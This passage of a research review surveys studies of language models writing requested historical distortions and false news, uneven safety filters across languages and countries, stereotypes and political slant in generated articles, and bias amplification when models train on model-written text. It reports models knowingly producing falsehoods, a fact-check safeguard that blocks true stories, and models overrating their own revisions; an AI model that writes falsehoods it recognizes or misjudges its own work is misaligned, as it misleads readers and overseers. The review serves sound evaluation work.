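But models often don't refuse to write a falsehood they recognize. For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 contested historical events from 45 countries, each with an accurate account and a documented distortion. They asked five models about these events neutrally, then asked for the distorted version. Three other models judged the responses by majority vote. Depending on the model, 10.6 to 31.6 percent of responses to neutral requests strayed from the accurate account, mostly by leaving out or softening the worst facts. When the researchers asked for the distortion,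 the range was 80.7 to 96.9 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini went from 11.5 to 80.7 percent, so it must have written the false version of many events that it could describe accurately.

Ortu and colleagues also give rates by country for the neutral requests, but most countries have too few events for these rates to settle the question. Iran's rate, the highest, is based on a single event, and 38 of the 45 countries and regions together account for only 15.8 percent of the events, about two each.

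A better test would be to ask the model in a separate conversation whether each claim is true, and then compare countries only on claims that it confidently labels false. If the gap disappeared, missing knowledge would be the likely cause, but if it remained, the model would be writing stories it labels false more readily about some countries than others. Researchers could also attach an equally clear fact-check to every request, because any remaining gap would then be unlikely to come from missing knowledge. Khan and colleagues did neither, so their results fit both explanations. Llama judged African claims poorly, so missing knowledge probably accounts for a good part of the gap.

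It is also unclear whether the gap is bias amplification, because establishing that requires a comparison with an earlier model. A model that has only been pre-trained has not learned to refuse, and would presumably write false articles about every country at a similar rate. If so, safety training created the gap by reducing the rate more for the US than for Eswatini. That would count as amplification even though the rate fell for both countries. This could be tested, since Meta publishes pre-trained versions of many of its models.

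### Why the language matters

Missing knowledge is a less natural explanation for the gaps between languages, because the model gets the same claim in every language. It could still have trouble using what it learned from English text when working in Nepali. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined models' internal states as they processed various harmful requests. In languages with less training text, the models refused less often, but their internal states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. If the same holds for false stories, the models detect that the request is harmful but fail to refuse it.

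A low rate can also mean that the model understood the requests poorly. GPT-4o complied less often in Igbo than in other languages, and Khan and colleagues suspect that it tends to refuse when it has trouble understanding a request. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Aya 101 produced harmful answers 35 percentage points less often in Yoruba, another Nigerian language, than in English, but only because it understood so little Yoruba. Not all models refuse more often in Igbo. *LSR* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 percent of harmful requests in English and about 50 percent in Igbo, though it tested only 14 requests per language.

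### Filters and fact-checking by search

Many services run requests through a safety classifier before the main model receives them. Khan and colleagues tested three generations of Meta's Llama Guard on all 669,280 requests. The first two flagged about 10 percent of requests or less in every language. The third, which added a category for defamation, flagged 42.6 percent in English but 9.1 percent in Igbo. Google's ShieldGemma-27B flagged 6 percent in English and none in Igbo, even though its instructions prohibited misinformation.

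Filters miss some of these requests partly because their categories don't cover them. A false story about a country's job market defames nobody, so a defamation category doesn't apply to it. The amount of text available in each language doesn't fully explain the differences between languages, because Llama Guard 3 flagged more requests in Urdu (50.3 percent) than in English. Every request in this test was for a false story, so the results show true positive rates but not false positive rates, and a filter that flagged half of all Urdu requests, including honest ones, would have scored just as well.

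The other safeguard checked claims against search results. Llama turned each request into a search query, a search service returned five documents, and Llama decided whether they supported or contradicted the claim. If they contradicted it, the system refused the request. This reduced the misinformation generation rate by up to 53 percent, but it also blocked many true stories, because the system tended to reject claims it could not clearly confirm.

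Accuracy was highest for claims about the US. For several regions, including Nepal, Iran and Pakistan, searches worked best in the local language, presumably because most of the coverage is in that language. Igbo was an exception, with low accuracy throughout. Whether a true story passed the check depended more on the search language than on the region, so the check could put a Nigerian reporter who writes in Igbo at a disadvantage to a colleague who covers the same event in English.

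### Do the gaps persist in 2026?

GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B both date from 2024, and there seems to be no comparable country-by-country test of the leading models of late 2026. Some newer chatbots refuse far more often. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (2026) tested six chatbots with requests for health disinformation. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT refused every request, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini showed substantial weaknesses. A chatbot that refuses everything can't have a gap between countries, so Llama's rates in English, which ranged from 63 to 83 percent, are weak evidence about chatbots in general.

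Evidence on languages is mixed. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found generally weaker safeguards outside English, but the two models it tested differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili, which suggests that developers' choices matter as well as the language. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Gemini 2.0 Flash was about as safe in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin as in English. This is hard to reconcile with the large gaps that *LSR* reports for that model's successor, which refused about 55 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba. The two studies used different requests and measures, and *LSR*'s figures are less reliable because it used few requests.

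Differences also appear when people ask innocent questions. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports an audit of 11 chatbots on ten pro-China false claims by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The chatbots repeated false information in 33 percent of answers to ordinary users' questions in Mandarin and 24 percent in English. They repeated claims about Taiwan more often than claims about the West (35 against 20 percent). There is plenty of Mandarin text, but Lin and Blachez say the gap arises because Chinese state media dominate what the chatbots find in Mandarin and few international outlets cover Taiwan's local news.

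Three of the chatbots, including ChatGPT, did worse in English. Each chatbot's figure for a language is based on only 20 answers, so Meta AI's increase from 10 percent in English to 25 percent in Mandarin is a difference of three answers.

### Do models favor their home countries?

If developers' choices matter, a model might treat falsehoods that flatter its home country more leniently. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) tested this in March 2025 with the Chinese model DeepSeek, the French model Mistral, and two American models, xAI's Grok and a version of GPT-4o. Each model rated countries and six world leaders on a scale from 1 (very unfavorable) to 5 (very favorable), with sample sizes from 1,200 for DeepSeek to 10,000 for Mistral.

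The models did not generally favor their home countries. Mistral didn't rate Emmanuel Macron higher than the other models did, and all four rated Donald Trump negatively and Joe Biden positively. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, and higher in Chinese than in English. But it rated Macron above Xi, and it gave Taiwan and Japan the highest scores of the countries in the survey. Chang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek picked up Western views from its training text, nearly half of which was in English, and that its developers' rules then shifted some answers.

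To test whether favorable views lead to false beliefs, the researchers also told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favorably to regard a leader, then asked how strongly they agreed with false or misleading statements. The more favorable the assigned view, the more both models agreed with flattering statements. Agreement with hostile statements mostly fell, but only slightly for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek rejected those about Xi and Macron whatever view it was assigned. Because the researchers assigned the views, the experiment doesn't show that DeepSeek's own higher rating of Xi makes it spread falsehoods. The test also used just one flattering and one hostile statement per leader.

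### Disinformation tailored to a group

Models also differ in how well they tailor a false story to its readers. *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (Zugecova, Macko and colleagues, 2024) had six models write 2,268 English articles for seven target groups, based on six false narratives about health and politics. Three models then scored how well each article suited its audience, from 0 to 3. On a sample of 109 articles, their average scores correlated strongly with those of five human raters (0.76).

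Articles tailored to European conservatives scored highest, and those tailored to students and city dwellers scored lowest. Tailoring by politics worked better than tailoring by age or place of residence. But the researchers based their descriptions of the groups on European stereotypes, so a high score may mean only that an article matched a familiar stereotype of conservatives. They didn't test whether real conservatives found the articles more persuasive.

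A follow-up study found large differences between languages. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (Macko, 2026) tested 16 downloadable models on writing social media texts for particular groups and platforms. The models produced 17,280 texts in ten languages, half supporting a false narrative and half opposing it. Tailoring scores averaged 1.52 out of 3 in English, 0.99 in German and 0.60 in Estonian, the lowest. The judges were again language models and may themselves be better at English, but more obvious faults also varied by language. About a third of the texts in languages other than English and German contained stray or garbled material, compared with 2 percent of those in English.

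Better models had narrower gaps between languages. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, averaged 2.50 in English and 1.91 in Estonian. Models' weak writing in smaller languages has so far given speakers of those languages some accidental protection, which will shrink as models improve. Refusals don't make up for that loss, since 19 percent of the English texts contained a refusal message, compared with 9 percent of the Estonian texts and 5 percent of the Hungarian ones.

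## What stereotypes and political slants do models put into news-like text?

An article about Argentina winning the men's World Cup should mention more men than women, so a lopsided count of gendered words doesn't prove that its writer was biased. Studies that look only at a model's output have this problem because they can't show how a person would have covered the same subject. Researchers get around it with a paired design, in which they give a model the headline or a short summary of a published news article, have it write its own version, and measure the same property in both. If the model's versions consistently mention fewer women than the originals, the model has amplified the imbalance in the human articles, since both sets cover the same topics.

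The human articles are only a proxy for the model's training text, which may mention women less often than the New York Times does, so some of the apparent amplification may come from the model accurately reproducing that text. The design also tests only how a model writes a story, because a human editor chose which stories to cover.

Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, gave six models the headlines and first three words of Times articles published after the models' release, so the models couldn't have memorized them. The journalists used male pronouns 1.71 times as often as female ones. The ratio was between 1.86 and 1.89 for four sizes of Meta's LLaMA, 1.74 for Mistral and 1.64 for Falcon, so Falcon slightly reduced the bias. LLaMA raised the male share of pronouns from 63 to about 65 percent. Some of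 that small increase may come from using "he" for a person of unknown sex, because the models used more pronouns than the journalists did.

### Fewer mentions, but not a harsher tone

A better-known study, *Bias of AI-generated content* (Fang, Che and colleagues, 2024), covers models released between 2019 and 2023, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers had seven models write articles from 8,629 New York Times and Reuters headlines. They measured words referring to each group as a share of all gender-related or race-related words. The share of female words differed from that in the original articles by an average of 15.4 percentage points for ChatGPT and 32.0 points for GPT-2.

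Those averages ignore direction, so an article with too many women counts the same as one with too few. The race results, in percentage points, show how much this matters:

| Model | Average difference, ignoring direction | Net change, white | Net change, Black | Net change, Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grover (2019) | 37.4 | +20.1 | -11.7 | -8.3 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 40.3 | +3.6 | -2.0 | -1.7 |
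| ChatGPT (2022) | 23.3 | +2.4 | -1.9 | -0.4 (not significant) |
| LLaMA-7B (2023) | 29.1 | +2.7 | -2.8 | +0.2 (not significant) |

Most of ChatGPT's 23-point difference canceled out across articles. All seven models shifted toward white people and away from Black people, which is evidence of amplification, but only Grover's shift was large. The average difference was generally smaller in larger models, though part of that may only reflect better models following the headline more closely.

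For gender, Fang and colleagues looked only at original articles that mentioned women. The female share fell in 57 percent of ChatGPT's versions and 74 percent of Grover's. This selection makes the models look worse because it excludes originals with a female share of zero, where the share could only have stayed the same or risen. If a second reporter with the same habits as the first had covered the same events, this selection would also have produced more falls than rises. ChatGPT's 57 percent is therefore weak evidence of bias against women.

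The results on tone are weaker still. ChatGPT's version was more negative about women than the original in 39.5 percent of cases, and only GPT-2 exceeded half, at 51.3 percent. For Black people, no model reached half. Fang and colleagues nevertheless report notable discrimination against both groups, partly because the articles that became more negative did so considerably. Their data better support the finding that models mention Black people modestly less often than the finding that models write more negatively about either group.

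### Scripts and invented people

More recent evidence on gender comes from entertainment. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked 695 people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria whether men or women usually do each of 22 jobs and household tasks. Eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, gave answers that largely matched the survey. But when the models wrote scripts and other media about an unspecified person in the same roles, the main characters shifted toward men by 0.72 points on a scale from -2 (male) to 2 (female). About a quarter of that shift came from coarser scoring of the scripts.

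The shift was significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. When the researchers asked in English for scripts about India, Kenya or Nigeria, the shift was much smaller and could have been chance, so a test in English alone would have missed it. The models amplified a bias relative to what people in these countries believe, but roughly reproduced the bias in film and television, where about three quarters of characters are men.

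Propagandists also invent people, as the Iranian operators did with their seven journalists. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five downloadable models write self-descriptions and social media bios as members of 15 groups defined by gender and race or ethnicity. Texts for nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were less varied and contained more words that set the group apart. Typical words were "vibrant" and "proud" for Hispanic women, "faith" and "hospitality" for Middle Eastern men, and "computer" and "beer" for white men. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5 percent of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8 percent for other groups.

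The small OLMo-2-7B did best, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worst. The wording of the prompt also mattered a lot. The models stereotyped less when the prompt used a name such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of "a Hispanic woman", or presented the person's details as answers in an interview.

Lutz and colleagues identified distinctive words by comparing each group with white or male personas, a choice that could by itself make other groups look unusual. But their measure of variety uses no reference group, and it gave similar results. They didn't compare the texts with real people's self-descriptions, so the results show unequal treatment but don't establish amplification.

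### Political slant and instruction tuning

Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, applied the paired design to politics. They selected 2,100 human articles with summaries by journalists, 300 each on politics, business, religion, LGBT issues, ecology, guns and sport (as a control). Nine models wrote three versions of every article from its summary: one with no political instruction, one "left-wing" and one "right-wing". That makes 56,700 articles. Classifiers then estimated the probability that each article was left-wing or right-wing:

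slant = P(right) − P(left)

shift = slant of the model's article − slant of the human article

If the original scores 0.10 and the model's version scores -0.20, the shift is -0.30, a move to the left. A negative shift doesn't necessarily mean the new article is left-wing, because the model may only have moved a right-leaning original to the center.

Five of the nine models had instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and good answers so that it does what users ask. Four of these (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2-Chat and Mistral Chat) shifted clearly to the left even without a political instruction, and GPT-4 had the strongest slant overall. The fifth, Google's Gemma Instruct, stayed near neutral. The four base models, which had only pre-training, leaned slightly left.

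The study includes base versions of three of the tuned models, which can serve as baselines. Llama 2 and Mistral became more slanted with tuning, which counts as amplification, but Gemma did not. The comparison is imperfect because base models only continue a text, so they needed differently worded prompts. They also responded inconsistently to the words "left-wing" and "right-wing", so their apparent neutrality may partly reflect erratic writing.

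### Can a slanted classifier measure slant?

All of these political results depend on classifiers that may themselves be biased to the left or right. Taking the difference between the scores of the original and the model's version cancels errors that affect both equally, such as scoring every article 0.1 too far left. But if a classifier mistakes a chatbot's formal, measured tone for left-wing writing, it will score only the model's version too far left, and the error will look like a political shift.

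Trhlik and Stenetorp took sensible precautions. They trained two classifiers, found that one erred to the left and the other to the right, and averaged their scores. They added translated German news to the training data to make it less American. They also repeated the measurement with five language models as judges. The results again showed that the tuned models mostly leaned left and the base models were close to neutral, but they differed from the classifiers' results on which topics were most slanted. However, averaging can't remove an error that both classifiers share, and the researchers didn't have people rate the articles.

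The language models were also slanted when they rated the politics of articles. Relative to the average of all five, Mistral Chat placed articles further left and Llama 2-Chat placed them further right, while GPT-3.5 and Gemma Instruct stayed near the middle. Each model also rated its own articles as leaning more strongly in whichever direction it found in the articles overall. Llama 2-Chat was especially likely to call its own articles right-wing, although they leaned left according to the combined results.

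Newer models still judge articles' political slant poorly. In *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026), Kennedy, Parker and colleagues had nine models label 12,000 articles, divided equally among left, center and right. The correct labels came from AllSides, a company whose in-house experts rate articles through several rounds of review (*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, 2026). The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 48 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 47.5 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. The commercial models all chose "center" too often. AllSides' ratings are themselves judgments, and the models may not have had the same guidance as the experts, so not every disagreement is a mistake by the model.

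Two other papers give further reasons to use human readers. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that people and models differ systematically in how they perceive slant. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), models that edited partisan news to make it more acceptable to the other side overestimated how well their edits worked on people.

When a slant classifier is used on machine-written text, the check against human ratings has to include such text. The classifier in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) correctly categorized over 70 percent of the articles that people saw as clearly partisan, but those articles were from 2013, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a chatbot's prose. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) checked its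 classifier, GPT-5.2, on both human-written and machine-written text. GPT-5.2 agreed with human labels on ideology 80 percent of the time, though on only 25 articles and 75 summaries.

### Slant that nobody asked for

Xia and colleagues' main experiment is the best recent evidence on slant that models introduce without being asked, because it tested products as people use them. In early 2026 they opened 13,777 political articles from 15 US outlets in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet, and had each browser's built-in AI summarize them. The summaries mostly preserved neutrality or reduced slant. Of the neutral articles, 94.7 percent got neutral summaries, while 28.3 percent of left-leaning articles and 33.3 percent of right-leaning ones got less slanted summaries. The summaries were about equally factually accurate for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

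The browsers dampened slant overall, but not evenly. They toned down 41.2 percent of the articles that favored Republicans and 22.6 percent of those hostile to them. Edge was the most lopsided, reducing the slant of 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones. Xia and colleagues suspect that the gap between favorable and hostile articles reflects differences in how journalists express the two attitudes. Hostile articles were five times as common in the sample, so an average browser still toned down more of them in total, about 950 compared with about 340 favorable ones.

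Some models move text away from the center. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left, center and right-leaning articles to combine into summaries. Gemma-3-27B's output was 66 percent right-leaning, while output from small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was up to 54 percent left-leaning. Only 4 to 22 percent of the output was centrist, depending on the model. Combining several articles is a different task from summarizing one, and the studies used different classifiers, which may explain part of the conflict. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the common claim that language models always lean left.

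### Slant on request

A propagandist doesn't need a model with the right default slant, because they can ask for the slant they want. Kennedy and colleagues tested this by having the nine models summarize 1,000 articles with instructions to take a left or right perspective, among others. Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged the results. For the commercial models, the share of summaries that came out as requested was:

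| Model | Left-leaning on request | Right-leaning on request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 32.4% |

All five models produced left-leaning text more reliably than right-leaning text, and the downloadable models were generally poor at right-leaning summaries. Most failed attempts were centrist rather than slanted the opposite way. Trhlik and Stenetorp found the same asymmetry in older models, which mostly wrote centrist articles when asked for right-wing ones. The researchers regenerated any article that contained a warning message, so their results don't show how often the models produced such warnings.

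Some of the asymmetry may come from the judge, Gemini, which tended to overuse the "center" label on human articles and so may have missed mild right-wing slant in the summaries. It could evidently recognize stronger right-wing slant, since it labeled 83.4 percent of Grok's right-wing summaries as right-wing. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that cautious safety training pushes most models toward the center and that Grok has looser restrictions, but they didn't test this explanation.

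Requests for sexist articles met more resistance. Fang and colleagues told their seven models to write as a journalist who believed in androcentrism, a male-centered view of the world. ChatGPT refused 89 percent of the time, and no other model refused at all. But 60 percent of the articles ChatGPT did write gave less space to female-related topics than the originals, compared with 26 percent of its usual articles. The instruction may not explain the whole increase, because the requests ChatGPT accepted may have concerned different subjects from those it refused.

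For disinformation, the slant a model produces on request matters more than the slant it produces without being asked, because the intent to deceive comes from the operator, who can pick whichever model produces the slant they want. Most models are weak at writing right-wing text, but this gives little protection as long as even one model, such as Grok 4, writes both left-wing and right-wing text well. An article can also be slanted without containing a false statement. Whether a model will write a false story at all is a separate question, and the answer varies by country and language.

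Slant that nobody requested does more harm to honest users, such as an editor who wants a neutral summary and has no reason to check it for slant. It can still affect disinformation indirectly. If an operator specifies only the story and a fake witness's name, the model fills in the rest and may draw on stereotypes about people like that witness. And if machine-written news is used to train later models, a small slant could grow.

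## Does bias grow when models are trained on text written by models?

Machine-written news doesn't disappear after people have read it. Some of it ends up in the training text of later models, in a loop known as recursive training:

1. A developer trains a model on human text, and the model picks up the text's imbalances.
2. People use the model to write articles and posts, and put some of them on the web.
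3. The developer, or a competitor, collects web text for the next model and gets some of the first model's writing with it.
4. The next model learns from the mixture. If the first model enlarged an imbalance, the next one starts from the enlarged version and may enlarge it again.

### A 60/40 split over ten rounds

Suppose human news stories call an unnamed official "he" 60 percent of the time and "she" 40 percent. Each model learns the exact split in its training text and then writes all the training text for the next model. The split stays at 60/40 if each model picks words in proportion to their learned probabilities, but "she" disappears after one round if it always picks the more likely word.

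The usual setting for favoring likelier words falls between these extremes. It raises each probability to a power and rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent. With a power of 1.25 (a "temperature" of 0.8), a share p for "he" becomes

p^1.25 / [p^1.25 + (1 − p)^1.25]

The table gives the share of "he" in the training text. In the last column, half of each new training text is fresh human writing.

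| Round | Draws in proportion | Favors the likelier word | Favors the likelier word, half human text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (human text) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 62.4% | 61.2% |
| 2 | 60% | 65.3% | 61.9% |
| 3 | 60% | 68.8% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 60% | 77.5% | 62.8% |
| 10 | 60% | 97.8% | 63.0% |

Sampling the two words in proportion to their shares of the training text keeps the split stable only on average. If each round's training text mentioned 100 officials, chance would typically move each word's share by about 5 points per round, and eventually one word would disappear permanently.

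### How much human text is enough?

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a limit on this growth. In their model of the web, every round adds m new examples from people and k from the latest model to everything collected so far. Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model's bias can differ from that of its training data. The model's bias then never differs from that of the original human data by more than

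(m + k) / m × δ

The limit holds for any number of rounds. In the example, one round never adds more than about 5 points, whatever the starting share. If half of the new text is human, the limit is 2 × 5 = 10 points, and the model's output settles about 6 points above the human text. If only a tenth is human, the limit is 50 points, which rules nothing out because "he" can't gain more than 40. The share of "he" in the training text would climb to about 92 percent.

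The proof assumes that people keep writing as they did before. If they start to imitate the machine text they read, fresh human text will limit the bias less.

Taori and Hashimoto also tested the loop on a small version of GPT-2 that completed half-finished sentences, with 80 percent of each round's new examples coming from the model. They tracked repetitive text by counting quotation marks. When the model picked at random from the more likely words, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per completion over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable passage as a whole, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7 and exceeded their estimate of the limit. This shows that the limit is hard to apply in practice, but it doesn't contradict the proof, because they had to estimate δ from the first model.

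### GPT-2 trained on its own news

In a study that appeared in December 2025, Wang and colleagues studied this question using political news. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 articles published by US outlets between 2012 and 2018, with equal numbers from outlets that AllSides rated left, center and right. They called the resulting model Generation 0. For each article, they gave it the headline and then the body in blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), and it continued each one for another 64. They joined the continuations to make a new article. They then trained Generation 1 on the 1,518 new articles, and repeated the process up to Generation 10.

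A classifier then labeled each article's political leaning. Before any fine-tuning, 46.8 percent of GPT-2's articles were labeled right-leaning, 47.9 percent center, and about 5 percent left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7 percent. That share peaked at 67.6 percent in Generation 6 and then leveled off. The center share stayed around 35 percent, so the right gained mostly at the expense of the left.

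The program always picked the most likely word, which is the setting where the imbalance in the 60/40 example grows fastest. But another version of the paper reports a similar shift under three ways of choosing words, so this setting can't fully explain the shift.

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Overfitting means training for so long that the model nearly memorizes its training text. They used 25 passes through the text instead of 5. The idea comes from Taori and Hashimoto, who found that a memorizing model reproduces the proportions in its data more faithfully. It slowed the drift at first but didn't prevent it later, and the writing got worse.
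- Preservation means keeping 10 percent of the real articles in every round. The right-leaning share ended near 42 percent, lower than before any fine-tuning.
- Accumulation means training each generation on all earlier datasets, including the real articles, as well as the newest one. This also ended near 42 percent.

By Generation 10, real articles made up only about a tenth of the text under either of the last two remedies. That was enough here, perhaps because each continuation started from a block of a human article, but it isn't enough in the 60/40 example.

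Two of the three strategies stopped the bias from growing with the balanced articles, although Wang and colleagues have also summarized these results as showing that none did. Their summary fits a second experiment better, in which they first fine-tuned GPT-2 only on center-leaning articles. Even with preservation, the share of center-leaning output rose from 72.9 to 88.2 percent. The bias grew compared with the earlier model, but the output was still less lopsided than the human text, which was all center-leaning. Preserving more of those articles could hardly have reduced the bias.

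### Is the drift just model collapse?

Model collapse is the general loss of quality and variety in models that train on model-written text. Rare words and ideas disappear first, because a finite sample of text can easily miss them, and the next model can't learn what the sample doesn't contain. GPT-2 clearly collapsed in this experiment. By Generation 10, one article on immigration consisted largely of "the president" repeated.

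Wang and colleagues argue that the political drift is a separate process from model collapse. Part of their evidence is a simulation with 100,000 samples per round, enough to make sampling errors negligible. They started from a lopsided distribution and trained toward a balanced one, giving extra weight to whatever was already likely under the current model. The estimates drifted toward the original imbalance, but stayed balanced when the extra weight was removed. Bias can therefore grow without the sampling errors that drive collapse, though the simulation doesn't show that GPT-2 learns this way, because the researchers built the extra weight into it.

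They also searched 66 fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 for neurons (the model's small computing units) whose changes tracked either the political slant or the quality of the text. Of 9,216 neurons, 389 tracked both, compared with about 363 expected by chance. This fits the claim that the two processes are separate, but it is weak evidence. At the 5 percent significance level they used, about 460 neurons would seem to track each property even if none did, and a neuron that tracks the slant doesn't necessarily cause it.

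Collapse also makes the slant harder to measure. The classifier was trained on human articles, so there is little reason to trust it on garbled ones. It gave a Generation 4 article a 99.5 percent probability of leaning right. That article repeatedly called the president "a man of action" and attributed Donald Trump's travel ban to Barack Obama. The Generation 10 article, which repeated "the president" over and over, still got a 58 percent probability. The increase over the first few generations is therefore more credible than the later figures. The researchers also read one article closely across generations and saw its framing move right as early as Generation 0, when "undocumented immigrants" became "illegal immigrants".

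### Why did GPT-2 drift to the right?

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation from the study of human culture. In iterated learning, each person learns something from the previous person's answers and then produces answers for the next. In one experiment, people had to learn how two quantities were related. Whatever the first person had seen, each chain of learners settled within a few generations on the same simple rule, that one quantity rises steadily with the other. Such a chain ends up reflecting the learners' prior, the expectations they had before seeing any evidence.

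According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), Ren and colleagues' central result is that repeated self-training steadily amplifies the biases in a language model's prior if the model learns from examples roughly as a Bayesian learner does. Such a learner combines its prior with the evidence according to the rules of probability. "Bias" here means any preference, harmful or not.

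On this account, GPT-2 moved right because it already wrote few left-leaning articles before the experiment. A loop that started from one of the left-leaning chatbots in the previous section would presumably drift left. The theory doesn't easily explain the size of the shift, since a loop that only returned GPT-2 to its original tendencies would have stopped near 47 percent. Always picking the most likely word could account for the rest of the shift.

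Most research on iterated learning assumes that all learners have the same biases, according to an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and what happens when their biases differ is an open question. A model trained on web text in 2026 learns from people and from many competing models, whose biases may partly cancel out.

### Results from 2026 on newer models

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeated the loop with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model newer than GPT-2 but still very small. They used 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 occupations. In the "seeded" version, the model received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, so about half of the text was still written by people. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote entire biographies after seeing three real ones.

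After each round, the model read real biographies and had to pick the right occupation for each from two options. The gap score combines the differences between the model's true positive rates for men and women across occupations, and a score of 0 would mean no difference. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and guessing would get about 25 percent of the answers right.

| Round | Gap, seeded | MMLU, seeded | Gap, few-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
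| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this, since the gap grew while the seeded model's knowledge was almost intact. But the gap in that model grew most in round 4, after its MMLU score had dropped by more than 6 points. They also note that perplexity improved throughout, from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded version. However, they measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement may mean only that the text had become more predictable.

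In the few-shot version, the gap returned almost to its starting point, but this may be because the model had become worse at recognizing both men's and women's jobs. By then, its accuracy on occupations had fallen from 80 to 72 percent, and its MMLU score was no better than chance.

The researchers also ran a version in which every round trained a fresh copy of the starting model, so only the text carried over between rounds. The seeded gap jumped to 17.5 in the first round and was 17.9 after the fifth, and the models lost much less knowledge. Bias therefore grew without severe collapse, but nearly all the growth came from the first exposure to machine-written text, with little sign of compounding.

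Guo and colleagues used larger models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, for ten generations of 50,000 passages each. They studied language structure, including how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar grammar, but didn't measure social or political bias. Without filtering, this grammatical consistency first rose and then fell well below its starting level. Keeping the 70 percent of passages that a larger model scored highest for clear, coherent content sustained the consistency, but keeping a random 70 percent didn't.

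Developers filter their training text too, and these results suggest that a good filter can prevent some of the damage. But a filter that selects coherent articles won't remove a slant if the slanted articles are just as coherent. A filter that uses a model as the judge could also add a slant. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), GPT-4 and Gemini repeatedly revised their own text based on their own feedback. Over ten rounds, both increasingly overrated the results, without any retraining.

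Larger models could amplify bias either more or less than smaller ones. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* tested classifiers and found that those with too few parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) amplified bias most, but large ones amplified it too. These experiments don't show how fast bias would grow in a leading model of late 2026. The theory and the GPT-2 results both suggest that a steady supply of varied human text matters more than the number of training rounds.

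### Classifiers that learn from other models' labels

The same loop can occur in classifiers when a model's labels replace human labels in the next training set. Taori and Hashimoto tested this on the dataset that includes the cooking pictures. For activities that mostly showed women, 70 percent of the people in the data were women, and the first model already predicted women 90 percent of the time. After 16 rounds in which the model supplied 80 percent of the new labels, that figure rose to 97 percent. When people supplied half of the new labels, it still reached 95 percent. For activities that mostly showed men, the predictions shifted further toward men.

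Bias grew much less on an easier task. In a dataset where half of the pictures showed dogs, the share that the model labeled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, although the model again supplied 80 percent of the new labels. The first dog classifier had closely reproduced the proportions in its data, so there was little error to compound.

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) study what happens when models are trained on text or pictures generated by earlier models, or on labels those models assigned. They find that such training can reduce accuracy, fairness and the representation of minorities.

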